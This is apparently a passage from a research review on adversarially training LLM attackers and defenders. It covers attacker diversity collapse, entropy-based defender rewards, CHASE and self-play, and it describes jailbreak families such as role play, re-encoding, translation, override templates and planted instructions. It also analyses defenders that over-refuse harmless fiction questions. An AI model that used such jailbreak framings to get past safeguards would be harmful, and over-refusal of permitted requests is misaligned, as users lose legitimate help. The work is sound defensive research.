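A changing defender could plausibly cause this narrowing. As it learns to refuse one method after another, fewer attacks work, and the attacker might concentrate on those. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by comparing three versions of the training, called arms: one repeats the co-training, one freezes the defender, and one keeps the defender's updates but halves the attacker's learning rate. An iteration is one batch of attacks followed by one attacker update. Success in the table means the share of all attacks on the test requests that worked against the original defender.

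| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker facing a frozen defender narrowed before the co-trained attacker did, which is the opposite of what should happen if defender updates were the main cause. By iteration 24, the co-trained attacker had narrowed about as much, and the remaining difference of 0.033 was small enough to be chance. Tava concludes that defender updates delay narrowing by about six iterations but don't prevent it. One likely reason is that an attack that worked earlier may fail against the updated defender, so the attacker takes longer to settle on it.

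The evidence that defender updates don't prevent narrowing is much stronger than the evidence that they delay it. All four co-trained runs in the two studies ended with an ADR between 0.55 and 0.64. The evidence for a delay comes from one run per arm. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2, and the frozen arm's first two attacker updates happened to be extremely large.

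The three earlier runs also make the six-iteration figure doubtful. Their defenders were updating too, but their ADR first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, hardly later than in the frozen arm. At iteration 12 their ADR was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, well below the new co-trained arm's 0.891 but above the frozen arm's 0.496. A delay therefore seems likely, but it may be shorter than six iterations.

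Halving the learning rate seems mostly to have slowed both the attacker's learning and its loss of variety. At iteration 12, this attacker had kept almost all its variety but had barely learned to attack. When between 40% and 50% of its attacks worked, its ADR averaged 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the co-trained attacker and 0.68 for the one facing a frozen defender. Each average comes from at most four checkpoints. Its ADR had levelled off at about 0.7 by the end, and it isn't clear whether it would have fallen further. A developer who lowers the learning rate to preserve variety may therefore just have a weaker attacker for longer.

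Tava's defenders were also easy to beat. Each defender update took only about twelve optimisation steps. Late in training, the defender preferred the refusal in all the recent training pairs that Tava checked, but 57% to 65% of the attacker's new prompts still succeeded against it. A defender that learned more from each round might delay the narrowing longer or make it worse. Tava didn't test the trained defenders on held-out attacks in either study, so the results don't show how much the narrowing harmed them.

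The timing may explain a disagreement with earlier work. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained a single model as both attacker and defender. Its attacks remained diverse, while those of an attacker trained alone started out scattered and converged on a few patterns. Tava's co-trained and frozen arms differed in much the same way at iteration 12, but the difference had disappeared by iteration 24. The two set-ups differ in many ways, so the earlier result might also hold over longer training.

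Training an attacker against several defenders may prevent narrowing better than updating a single defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers at OpenAI that learn mainly to plant malicious instructions in text that another model reads. In preliminary experiments with one defender, the attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Adding defenders that were robust to different attacks encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weakness. For example, if role play works against one bookshop assistant but fails against another, an attacker that always uses role play loses reward on the second.

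To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that succeeded against each defender on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned different attacks for different defenders. This is indirect evidence of variety, but it doesn't show how many methods the attacker used against any one defender.

### Why the reward is the likeliest cause

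Rewarding success tends to narrow an attacker if the successful attacks resemble one another more than the rest do. Tava checked this by dividing the mean distance between successful attacks by the mean distance between all valid attacks on the same requests. The ratio was below 1 at all 72 updates in the three earlier runs, and stayed between 0.70 and 0.93 throughout the three new arms. The smaller number of successful attacks doesn't explain this, because a random selection from a batch has, on average, the same mean distance as the whole batch.

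As with the bookshop attacker's three strategies, a kind of attack that succeeds more often than average gets a positive average advantage and becomes more common. Tava observed this pattern in the co-trained arm. Between iterations 9 and 14, attacks with the most common four-word opening had average advantages between 0.07 and 0.28, and the others had slightly negative ones. Once that opening dominated, its average advantage was close to zero, while attacks without it averaged between −0.12 and −0.18. Late in training, attacks without the opening still succeeded about half the time, but training suppressed them because they succeeded slightly less often than attacks with it.

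The differences in success also persisted. Tava matched each attack to the most similar one from the previous iteration on the same request. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. This advantage was about the same just after a defender update, between updates, and with a frozen defender. The attacker therefore had a consistent incentive to stay close to attacks that had worked.

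Tava also ruled out a flaw in how training selected its data. Each update used at most 512 randomly chosen attacks, which were as varied as the full batch. Unusually large updates can't be the main cause either, since the half-rate arm had none and still lost about 30% of its variety.

This makes the reward the most likely cause, but Tava didn't prove it. A direct test would be to change the reward and check whether the narrowing stops. Tava also didn't measure whether the updates made the successful attacks more probable. In the three earlier runs, families that were over-represented among the successes in one batch hardly grew in the next, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The families may be too broad to show the effect, since attacks can converge within a family.

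It is also uncertain why some framings have an advantage. They may exploit real weaknesses in the defender, or the classifier that judges success may be more likely to label certain answers as harmful. Nobody checked its decisions by hand, and a different classifier might have rewarded different attacks. The distances also come from a single encoder.

### One opening, many wordings

Tava also measured variety in wording by comparing the three-word sequences in each pair of attacks. The distance is the share of all their sequences that appear in only one of the two. For attacks on the same request, it averaged 0.95 at the first iteration and stayed within a few per cent of that in every arm, so by this measure the attackers lost almost no variety.

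Over the same period, most of the co-trained arm's attacks came to start with the same four words. The most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks between iterations 7 and 11, and in 83% to 88% between iterations 21 and 24. A shared opening hardly affects the three-word measure. An attack of 55 words contains 53 three-word sequences, so two such attacks that share only their first four words have 2 of 104 distinct sequences in common, and their distance is still 0.98.

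Other measurements suggest that the attacks had become alike in substance, which their first four words alone can't show because two attacks can start the same way and then go in different directions. The mean embedding distance between attacks on the same request fell from 0.211 to 0.109, and hypothetical framing rose from 5% of the test attacks to about 60%. The mean distance between attacks on different requests also fell, from 0.232 to 0.136, so the attacker was using much the same pattern whatever harmful content it had to obtain. ADR doesn't capture that last change, which may matter most to a defender that sees the same pattern in nearly every training prompt.

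A novelty reward based on shared word sequences would have barely penalised these attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports the same weakness in attackers that plant malicious instructions. The attackers satisfied the diversity terms by rewording a few strategies, and their estimated coverage of a set of unseen attacks stopped growing during training.

Tava did not test a diversity reward. *DACE* (2026) adds one to co-training that works on strategies, and it retrains the defender on earlier attacks so that the defender doesn't forget them. *PIPETTE* rewards its attacker for strategies outside a collection of known ones. If the collection were fixed, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. If the collection held only the latest attacks, the attacker could return to an old strategy and earn the reward again. *PIPETTE* therefore rebuilds the collection at regular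 intervals.

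## Experiments on entropy in the defender's own training

An attacker can help a defender only by changing what it trains on. Two groups have instead used the entropy of the defender's own output, in opposite ways. Pu and colleagues reward a defender for identifying something new in a prompt, and give a larger reward when it was uncertain how to describe it. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a defender for answers it is confident in. Each group reports that its model resists nearly all the jailbreaks in its main tests, including some it hadn't trained on.

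### Naming the manipulation before answering

Pu and colleagues' method, Cognitive-Driven Defense, treats a jailbreak as a harmful request disguised with one or more basic manipulations, or meta-operations. They studied 13 published jailbreak techniques and listed 21 manipulations, including replacing words, translating, re-encoding or reversing text, nesting one scenario inside another, and distracting the model with irrelevant material. If new attacks mostly reuse or resemble these manipulations, a defender that looks for them should cope better than one that memorised particular attacks.

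Training has two stages. In the first, the defender learns by supervised fine-tuning to copy analyses written by another language model. Each analysis covers what the prompt appears to ask, anything suspicious in it, how a manipulation hides the real request, what that request is and how to respond. For the bookshop's question in shifted letters, the analysis might describe the prompt as an apparent word puzzle, name the manipulation as re-encoding, decode the question as a request for the novel's ending and recommend a refusal. Pu and colleagues used at most 1,904 examples in this stage and built the attacks among them with eight of the 13 techniques.

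The second stage is reinforcement learning on prompts built with the techniques they had held back. (They write that four remained, although taking eight from 13 leaves five.) For each prompt, the defender writes several outputs, each consisting of an analysis and an answer. An output earns one point for a correct answer and one for consistent reasoning. A language model judges the reasoning consistent if the analysis names only manipulations that correspond to something in the prompt, follows each one through in its later steps, and contains nothing harmful.

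The attack prompts stay the same throughout, so the defender explores only different ways of describing them. For example, it might describe the same role-play prompt as impersonation in one output and as emotional pressure in another.

### How EG-GRPO pays for new descriptions

EG-GRPO first normalises the rewards within each group, as ordinary GRPO does. Call the result for output $i$ $\tilde r_i$. A language model then picks out the manipulations named in the analysis and decides which of them aren't on the known list. Each new one earns a bonus, and the output's total becomes

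$$R_i=\tilde r_i+\sum_j\min\!\left(\alpha H_{ij},\ \frac{|\tilde r_i|}{\kappa}\right).$$

$H_{ij}$ is the average token entropy over the words that name the new manipulation. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy, and $\kappa$ limits the size of each bonus.

Pu and colleagues adapted the formula from the one Cheng and colleagues used for mathematics, with two changes. Cheng and colleagues add the term to each token's advantage separately, but Pu and colleagues sum the bonuses for a whole output and apply the total to every token in it, including those of the final answer. Pu and colleagues also allow one output to receive several bonuses.

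For example, a group of four outputs with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the normalised rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With $\kappa$ at 2, each bonus can be at most half the size of the normalised reward. The table gives the totals if the defender is unsure enough for every bonus to reach this limit.

| Reward | Normalised | Limit per bonus | Total, one bonus | Total, two | Total, three |
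|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 2.83 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.41 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

An output with an average reward earns no bonus, whatever it discovers. This seems to defeat part of the bonus's purpose. An analysis might correctly identify a manipulation that nobody had listed, with consistent reasoning, but still end in the wrong answer. In this group it would score 1 and earn no bonus for the discovery.

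The same limit applies when all the outputs in a group have equal rewards. Their normalised rewards are all zero, so the bonuses are zero too. If the bookshop's defender gives away the ending in every answer, and the judge gives all its analyses the same score, EG-GRPO learns as little from the group as ordinary GRPO. The bonus therefore can't help a defender start learning to resist attacks that always fool it.

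The bottom row of the table is more worrying, because two bonuses at the limit cancel the worst output's penalty, and with three the update makes that output more likely. Cheng and colleagues limited the bonus to prevent this reversal, but the limit works only if each token gets a single bonus. The worst output in this group has a wrong answer and inconsistent reasoning, possibly because it named manipulations that aren't in the prompt. If it invented three of them with enough uncertainty, its total could be positive. Limiting the sum of the bonuses instead of each one would prevent this.

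How often these cases arise depends on $\alpha$ and $\kappa$, and Pu and colleagues give neither value. They report that each batch contains 512 prompts and that the defender generates eight outputs per prompt, at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and with a maximum of about 1,000 tokens each. The clipping rule allows a token's probability to rise by 28% but to fall by only 20% before it removes the incentive for further change. A looser upper limit like this raised entropy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. If the plain GRPO baseline didn't also use the looser limit, part of any difference between the two methods could come from the clipping.

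It is also unclear whether the training prompts contained any new manipulations for the defender to discover. The same 13 techniques supplied both the list of known manipulations and the attacks in the prompts. If the list contained all 21 manipulations during reinforcement learning, an accurate analysis of the prompts would rarely find anything outside it. The defender would then earn bonuses mostly for unusual names and finer distinctions that the judge took to be new, or for manipulations it had made up. If the list contained only the manipulations from the first eight techniques, the defender could have made real discoveries. Pu and colleagues define the list as the one fixed during the supervised stage, which could mean either, and they don't report how often the defender earned a bonus.

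### What the bonus added

Pu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to test what each stage contributes. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for the four attacks they count as unseen. It has two columns for the full method because their August 2025 preprint contains two sets of results for it.

| Attack | No defence | Supervised stage | With plain GRPO | Full method, as listed in this test | Full method, from the main results |
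|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionAttack | 88.3 | 12.9 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| FlipAttack | 94.4 | 32.7 | 21.8 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| SeqAR | 93.2 | 27.9 | 16.1 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| QueryAttack | 91.1 | 24.9 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Mean | 91.7 | 24.6 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The figures for this test are labelled Qwen2.5-7B, but on all seven attacks they match the main results for Llama-3.1-8B to the second decimal. The last column shows the figures from the main results for Qwen2.5-7B. Someone seems to have copied the wrong row.

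With the last column substituted, the full method still beats plain GRPO on all four attacks. It lowers the mean ASR from 14.9% to 4.2%, a reduction of 72%, compared with 81% using the listed figures. If the results for the supervised stage and plain GRPO also came from Llama, the listed comparison would be correct. Plain GRPO already had an ASR below 2% on the three attacks that Pu and colleagues count as seen, so the bonus had little room to improve those results.

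Most of the protection came from the supervised stage, before reinforcement learning. Mean ASR fell by 88 points, of which the supervised stage accounts for about 67, plain GRPO for about 10 and the bonus for about 11. With supervised training alone, the model was roughly as robust as R2D, whose mean ASR on these attacks was 29%.

Chance could explain some of the individual differences. On JailbreakBench's 100 requests, the gap on FunctionAttack is about eight successful attacks compared with two or three. Across all four attacks, it is about 60 compared with 17, which is too large to be explained by chance in sampling the answers. But reinforcement learning results can also vary between training runs. Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if the training were repeated.

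The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. Unlike plain GRPO, EG-GRPO gives a bonus for new manipulations, and the bonus is larger when the defender's entropy over the words was higher. A version with a fixed bonus for each new manipulation would separate these two effects, but Pu and colleagues don't include one. They also don't report the defender's entropy during training. It may well have fallen, since the bonus uses the same detached entropy as Cheng and colleagues' term.

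### How unfamiliar the unseen attacks were

Pu and colleagues' list isn't supposed to cover these four attacks, but it includes reversing text, which FlipAttack does. The list came from the 13 techniques used in training, so at least one of those presumably reverses text too. The list also includes placing a request inside code or another format, which resembles the use of function calls and query languages, and fictional scenarios, which resemble SeqAR's invented characters.

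The four attacks still differ from those in training, and all of them succeeded against the undefended model. But some may be new variants of familiar families rather than held-out families. That would help explain why the supervised stage, which has no exploration, blocked about three quarters of them.

Pu and colleagues came closer to testing on held-out families when they left some of five attack methods out of training. Reinforcement learning reduced the ASR on the omitted methods, but the researchers compared the defender before and after the whole reinforcement learning stage. Plain GRPO lowered the mean ASR from 24.6% to 14.9% in the first test, so the bonus may have contributed little to the gains here.

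All of these rates might look higher under a less strict scoring rule. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. An answer that contains clearly prohibited material but doesn't fully do what the request asked gets a 4, so a defender could give many such answers and still have an ASR of zero. The same rule applied to every defence, so it may not affect their ranking much.

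### Effects on harmless requests

After training, the defender refused fewer harmless requests. On 8,000 requests from OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, the refusal rate fell from 15.1% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 11.9% to 6.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training a model to resist jailbreaks often makes it refuse more harmless requests. Writing an analysis before answering may let the defender recognise that an alarming phrase is harmless, and the 2,500 ordinary prompts in the training data may also have helped.

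Its answers to ordinary instructions changed little. The share that a judge preferred to GPT-4.1's answers fell from 24.6% to 23.8% for Qwen and from 30.1% to 29.0% for Llama. Pu and colleagues used 100 questions, so each drop is equivalent to about one question. STAIR, which blocked far fewer jailbreaks, did better on both measures for both models. These figures don't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because Pu and colleagues didn't measure helpfulness after plain GRPO.

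They also report that generating each token takes 12% to 18% longer with the defence. The defender writes an analysis before every answer, which probably adds more time but isn't included in this figure.

Pu and colleagues published the work at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. In the abstract, they still credit EG-GRPO with encouraging exploration of new manipulations. No one appears to have replicated the work independently.

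### Rewarding certainty

Shen and colleagues first ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts on each of four safety-trained models and computed the mean token entropy of every answer. Refusals from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.48 nats per token, and its harmful answers averaged 1.16. The other three models also had higher entropy in harmful answers than in refusals, but the gaps were smaller, between 0.37 and 0.50 nats.

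The entropies of refusals and harmful answers overlap a good deal, since their averages differ by 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations. If both followed bell curves with the same spread, a random refusal would have lower entropy than a random harmful answer only 66% to 76% of the time.

Shen and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models know when they should refuse. Another explanation, close to their own, is that safety training makes a model practise a small number of refusal formulas, which have low entropy because each word is easy to predict from the one before. Consistent with this, entropy was lowest on words that express refusal or mention harm, and highest on words that signal willingness to help. Low entropy may therefore show only that an answer is a stock phrase, not that the model has recognised anything harmful.

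Their method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), makes this measurement the reward. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $q$, the reward is

$$r=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$. No judge decides whether the answer is safe. GRPO compares four answers to each prompt, and a KL penalty of weight 0.001 limits how far the model can drift. Shen and colleagues trained for 30 steps with batches of 512, which comes to about 15,000 prompts. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, and the researchers used them without any labels.

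Suppose the bookshop's defender gives one refusal with an entropy of 0.5 nats per token and three answers that reveal the murderer, each with 1.1 nats per token. Normalising the rewards gives the refusal an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other answers −0.58. The judge's scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 gave the same advantages earlier, so entropy can replace the judge in this group without changing the advantages.

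Now suppose that all four answers reveal the murderer, with entropies of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A judge would give them equal scores, so the model would learn nothing. SIRL gives the most confident answer an advantage of 1.34, which trains the defender to reveal the ending more confidently. SIRL can therefore make refusals more frequent when the model already refuses some of the time, but it can't produce them for a disguise that always works.

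### SIRL's results against jailbreaks

The table gives SIRL's defence success rate, the percentage of attacks that failed, averaged over 20 jailbreak methods. Shen and colleagues compared SIRL with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning with a trained reward model, and DPO on pairs of safe and harmful answers.

| Model | No extra training | Supervised | Reward model | DPO | SIRL |
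|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3 | 88.3 | 87.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6 | 86.1 | 96.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 87.9 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 86.6 | 90.4 | 96.0 | 99.9 |

SIRL did best on every model, though DPO was never more than four points behind. SIRL also kept more of the models' usefulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO cut the win rate in a comparison of chat answers from 50.0% to 31.7%, while SIRL raised it to 51.9%.

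These attacks were much weaker than those Pu and colleagues used. Both groups tested an undefended Qwen2.5-7B on JailbreakBench with the ReNeLLM attack, which succeeded 94% of the time for Pu and colleagues and 16% for Shen and colleagues. One likely reason is that Shen and colleagues prepared the attack prompts against Llama-3.1-8B and then reused them on the other models, where they may have worked less well. The groups also used different judges and thresholds, so SIRL's 99.9% can't be compared with Cognitive-Driven Defense's 95.8% on its four unseen attacks.

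Seven of the 20 attack methods failed at least 95% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B when the model had no extra training. One of the seven, a cipher attack, never worked. As with Base64 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model may have been unable to read the cipher, so this result is weak evidence of how well SIRL would protect a more capable model.

The results are more informative for attacks that worked before training. Three widely shared role-play and override templates had succeeded between 43% and 53% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, and SIRL reduced this to 1% or less. Shen and colleagues describe the test methods as unseen in training. If so, a defender can become much more robust to unfamiliar attacks without any reward for exploration, provided it already refused some of them.

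The preprint's abstract claims a defence success rate of at least 89% against more than 20 methods, including adaptive attacks, but one of its own results is lower. When Shen and colleagues ran a random search for effective prompts directly against the trained models, SIRL stopped every attack on both Llama models but only 89% on Qwen2.5-3B and 71% on Qwen2.5-7B. It had stopped 93% of these attacks on Qwen2.5-7B when the prompts were prepared in advance. In the version of *Safety Instincts* accepted at the 2026 ICLR conference, the abstract keeps the 89% figure but describes the attacks as automated instead of adaptive.

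### Controls and risks

Shen and colleagues trained two models with other rewards to check that the direction of the reward matters. The table gives the average defence success rate in per cent. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model that generated it, so rewarding low perplexity also favours confident answers.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.3 | 84.7 |
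| High entropy | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Random numbers | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Low perplexity | 98.7 | 97.6 |
| Low entropy (SIRL) | 99.1 | 98.7 |

Random rewards changed almost nothing, so further training alone doesn't explain the gain. Rewarding high entropy made the models less safe and also worse at mathematics and programming. This is evidence against making uncertainty a goal in itself, but weaker evidence against EG-GRPO, in which a judge's verdict makes up most of the reward and the entropy term applies to only a few words.

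None of these controls distinguishes recognising harm from using stock phrases. A reward for stock phrases, whatever the content, might have done nearly as well on this test. A test of over-refusal would help distinguish the two, since a model that had learned to prefer stock refusals would also refuse harmless questions.

Shen and colleagues found that the models became increasingly cautious as training went on and occasionally refused harmless questions, while performance in mathematics first improved and then declined. They therefore stopped training after 30 steps, though the runs could continue to 50. On Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the weight of the KL penalty to a tenth of its usual value raised the defence success rate to 99.7% but lowered scores on general benchmarks, while a tenfold increase limited the rate to 93.6%. The main results include no test of over-refusal. The models kept their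 scores in chat, mathematics and programming, which rules out wholesale refusal but not refusals of borderline questions.

Other researchers have used entropy for different defensive purposes. TokenBuncher keeps it low to hinder harmful fine-tuning, and *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help detect risky prompts.

### Whether the two methods conflict

EG-GRPO and SIRL measure entropy in different places, so they are less opposed than they look. EG-GRPO measures it only on the words that name a new manipulation, which are part of the model's analysis. SIRL averages it over everything the model writes. In the published examples, the model trained with SIRL refuses in one or two sentences, without any analysis.

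An output can have a varied analysis and a predictable answer. By the chain rule,

$$H(\text{analysis},\text{answer})=H(\text{analysis})+H(\text{answer}\mid\text{analysis}).$$

If the bookshop's defender uses four analyses equally often and always ends with the same refusal, the first term is 2 bits and the second is zero. Training still has four lines of reasoning to compare, while customers get a consistent response. The two aims are therefore compatible if a developer applies one to the reasoning and the other to the final response.

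Applying SIRL's reward to the whole output would conflict with EG-GRPO's aim of encouraging new descriptions of manipulation. Suppose the defender writes four outputs for a prompt, each with an analysis of 200 tokens averaging 0.8 nats and a refusal of 20 tokens averaging 0.2. Three use a familiar five-token name for the manipulation, at 0.2 nats per token, and the fourth uses an unfamiliar one at 2 nats. The mean entropy is 0.75 nats for the first three outputs and 0.79 for the fourth. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so this difference of 0.04 gives the fourth output an advantage of −1.73 and the others 0.58 each. SIRL would therefore strongly discourage the new description. If it measured only the refusal, all four outputs would have the same reward and the new description would not be penalised.

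The analysis may not need much variety. *Beyond SFT* (2025) measured entropy in models that reason before answering, at the points where they reflect on their own reasoning. In every version of the models compared, entropy was markedly higher on competition mathematics than on safety prompts. The paper interprets this as a sign that hard problems require weighing several possible solutions, while safety prompts benefit from low uncertainty and stopping early. This is an observation about existing models, so it doesn't show what would happen if training raised or lowered the entropy. The result may also depend on the prompt. A plain harmful request leaves little to work out, but the defender has to decode a question written in shifted letters before it can recognise the request, and decoding is more like solving a puzzle.

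EG-GRPO may also resemble SIRL more in its effects than in its stated aim. It applies each output's total reward to every token, so training on an output that ends in a correct refusal makes that refusal more likely, and a bonus earned in the analysis makes it more likely still. Repeated over many prompts, this should lower the entropy of the final answer, which SIRL does directly. Both methods may therefore have produced defenders that refuse harmful requests with great confidence, and neither result shows that higher entropy made a defender more robust.

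The order of training would probably matter to a developer who wanted both. SIRL lowered entropy rapidly within its 30 steps. A defender trained that way first would give nearly identical outputs, so a judge would find few differences within a group for GRPO to learn from. It would make more sense to encourage exploration in the analysis first, while the outputs still vary, and make the refusals more certain afterwards. Neither group tried this, or applied a different entropy target to each part of the output.

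## Comparisons of defenders trained on explored and on fixed attacks

Pu, Shen and their colleagues kept the training prompts fixed and changed how the defender learned from them. Other researchers have changed the prompts, training one defender on attacks that a model discovered through reinforcement learning and another on attacks from a fixed source. They then test both on unfamiliar attacks. If exploration helps, the first defender should withstand more of the unfamiliar attacks without refusing more harmless requests.

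### An attacker without templates

In CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues give the attacker no example jailbreaks. It starts as Hermes 4, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters, and its only instructions are to rewrite a harmful request as one prompt with the same intent. Hermes 4's original training text presumably included material about jailbreaks, so the attacker has some prior knowledge, but it still has to find out which framings work.

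For each of 1,000 harmful requests, the attacker writes eight rewrites, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers them. GRPO then trains the attacker on the reward

$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I.$$

$r$, $s$ and $c$ are StrongREJECT's scores for refusal, specificity and convincingness, with the last two rescaled from 0 to 1. $I$ is a judge model's rating of how far the answer fulfils the original request. If the bookshop's attacker gets a detailed answer about the ending of a different novel, the first factor is high but $I$ is close to zero, so the attacker's reward is almost zero. On 100 test examples, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of three of the researchers.

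The defender starts as the same Llama model and trains on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had worked. It earns a reward of 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, depending on how well it explains the refusal and whether it offers a safe alternative. With GRPO alone, the defender refused only about half of the rewrites, so the researchers sampled many answers at a high temperature and added supervised training on the best refusals. Where the defender never refused, another model wrote the refusal. The supervised data also included refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary instructions.

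They then tested both models against five attack methods that neither had trained on. PAIR and TAP use a second model to refine prompts, and TAP searches a tree of alternatives. AutoDAN mutates prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAP uses persuasion, and the last method translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani. Across 100 requests from each of two datasets, the mean StrongREJECT score fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272.

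To test whether the source of the attacks mattered, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender the same way, but with stored PAIR prompts instead of the attacker's rewrites. It lowered the mean score by 28.6%. The table averages the scores over the two datasets.

| Attack | No extra training | Trained on PAIR | Trained on CHASE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.138 | 0.508 |
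| TAP | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.270 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.457 | 0.216 |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.270 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.103 | 0.097 |
| Mean of all five | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |
| Mean without PAIR | 0.432 | 0.393 | 0.213 |

The 28.6% figure makes the PAIR-trained defender look better than it was, because it includes results on PAIR, the attack it was trained on. On the four methods that were new to both defenders, training on PAIR lowered the mean score by 9%, while training on CHASE's attacks lowered it by 51%. The gaps on TAP, AutoDAN and PAP are too large to be due to chance in a sample of 200 requests, although a second training run could have produced somewhat different defenders.

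### What the comparison with PAIR isolates

Both defenders started from the same model and went through the same training stages, so the difference between them should come from the attacks. But the two sets of attacks may differ in many ways, and Markasserithodi and colleagues don't give the number of PAIR prompts or say how varied they were. Training on PAIR barely helped against TAP, which is odd because both methods refine prompts in a similar way. The stored PAIR prompts may have been an unusually narrow sample, in which case another fixed collection might have done better.

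The comparison also doesn't test an exploration incentive. CHASE's attacker has no entropy bonus or novelty reward, and explores only through GRPO's ordinary sampling. Markasserithodi and colleagues didn't measure how diverse its attacks were, but they say it converged on fictional framings because those earned the highest reward. This seems similar to the narrowing in AdvGRPO and in Tava's experiments. CHASE's attacks may therefore have helped because they resembled the test attacks, which also use a lot of fiction and role play, rather than because they were varied.

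The defender's behaviour on harmless requests fits this explanation. It answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. It complied with 96% of questions about the privacy of public figures and 76% of questions about definitions, but only 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of violent-sounding questions about games and stories. The defender seems to have learned to treat fiction as a warning sign. At the bookshop, it might refuse to discuss the plot of any murder mystery. Markasserithodi and colleagues present this trade-off as reasonable because role play is so common in real jailbreaks. However, they don't report XSTest results for the PAIR-trained defender, so some of CHASE's advantage could come from refusing more often in general.

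Training also made the defender worse at ordinary tasks. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades conversational answers from 1 to 10, its score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly because of weaker answers in mathematics, science and the humanities. This makes the safety results harder to interpret, because the StrongREJECT score also falls when harmful answers become less specific or less convincing. Against PAIR, that score fell by 28% on one dataset and 20% on the other. On the second, the refusal rate stayed at 11% after training, so the whole improvement came from poorer answers.

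The defender got worse against translated requests from JailbreakBench. Its refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%, and its StrongREJECT score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The PAIR-trained defender had almost the same score, 0.124, which suggests that the shared training procedure weakened refusals in other languages, whatever attacks it used.

JailbreakBench also supplies stored attack prompts and its own judge, which gives a check that doesn't rely on StrongREJECT. None of the stored PAIR prompts or optimised text strings worked on CHASE's defender, but hand-written role-play prompts succeeded 27.8% of the time. By contrast, in the live test, PAIR adapted its prompts to the defender and got past it on 89 of 100 requests.

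Markasserithodi and colleagues ran two more cycles, training the attacker and then the defender again in each. The mean score on the five attacks fell to 0.162 and then to 0.115, a total reduction of 76%. The share of CHASE's own attacks that drew an answer rose from 51% to 76%, but the answers became much less specific and convincing. The researchers report XSTest and MT-Bench results only for the first cycle, so it isn't clear how the later cycles affected the model's refusals of harmless requests or its general ability.

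### Self-play compared with fixed prompts

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* gives evidence from a different kind of comparison. Its method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender and updates it continually, so the attacks change as the defence improves. The model reasons privately before writing each prompt or answer. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. It also wins if the defender refuses a harmless one, so a defender that learned to refuse all fiction would quickly lose points.

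The paper gives a theoretical reason for training both sides. Suppose a harmful answer has negative reward for the defender, a bare refusal has zero, and the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. The defender can always get zero by refusing everything, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the defender's reward below zero, which contradicts equilibrium. Every answer at equilibrium is therefore safe, according to the judge.

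This argument assumes that the attacker can find any prompt that works. An attacker that has stopped sampling encoded questions may appear to have reached equilibrium when it has only stopped searching. The theorem therefore doesn't cover runs in which the attacker narrows its search, and the method doesn't guarantee that this won't happen.

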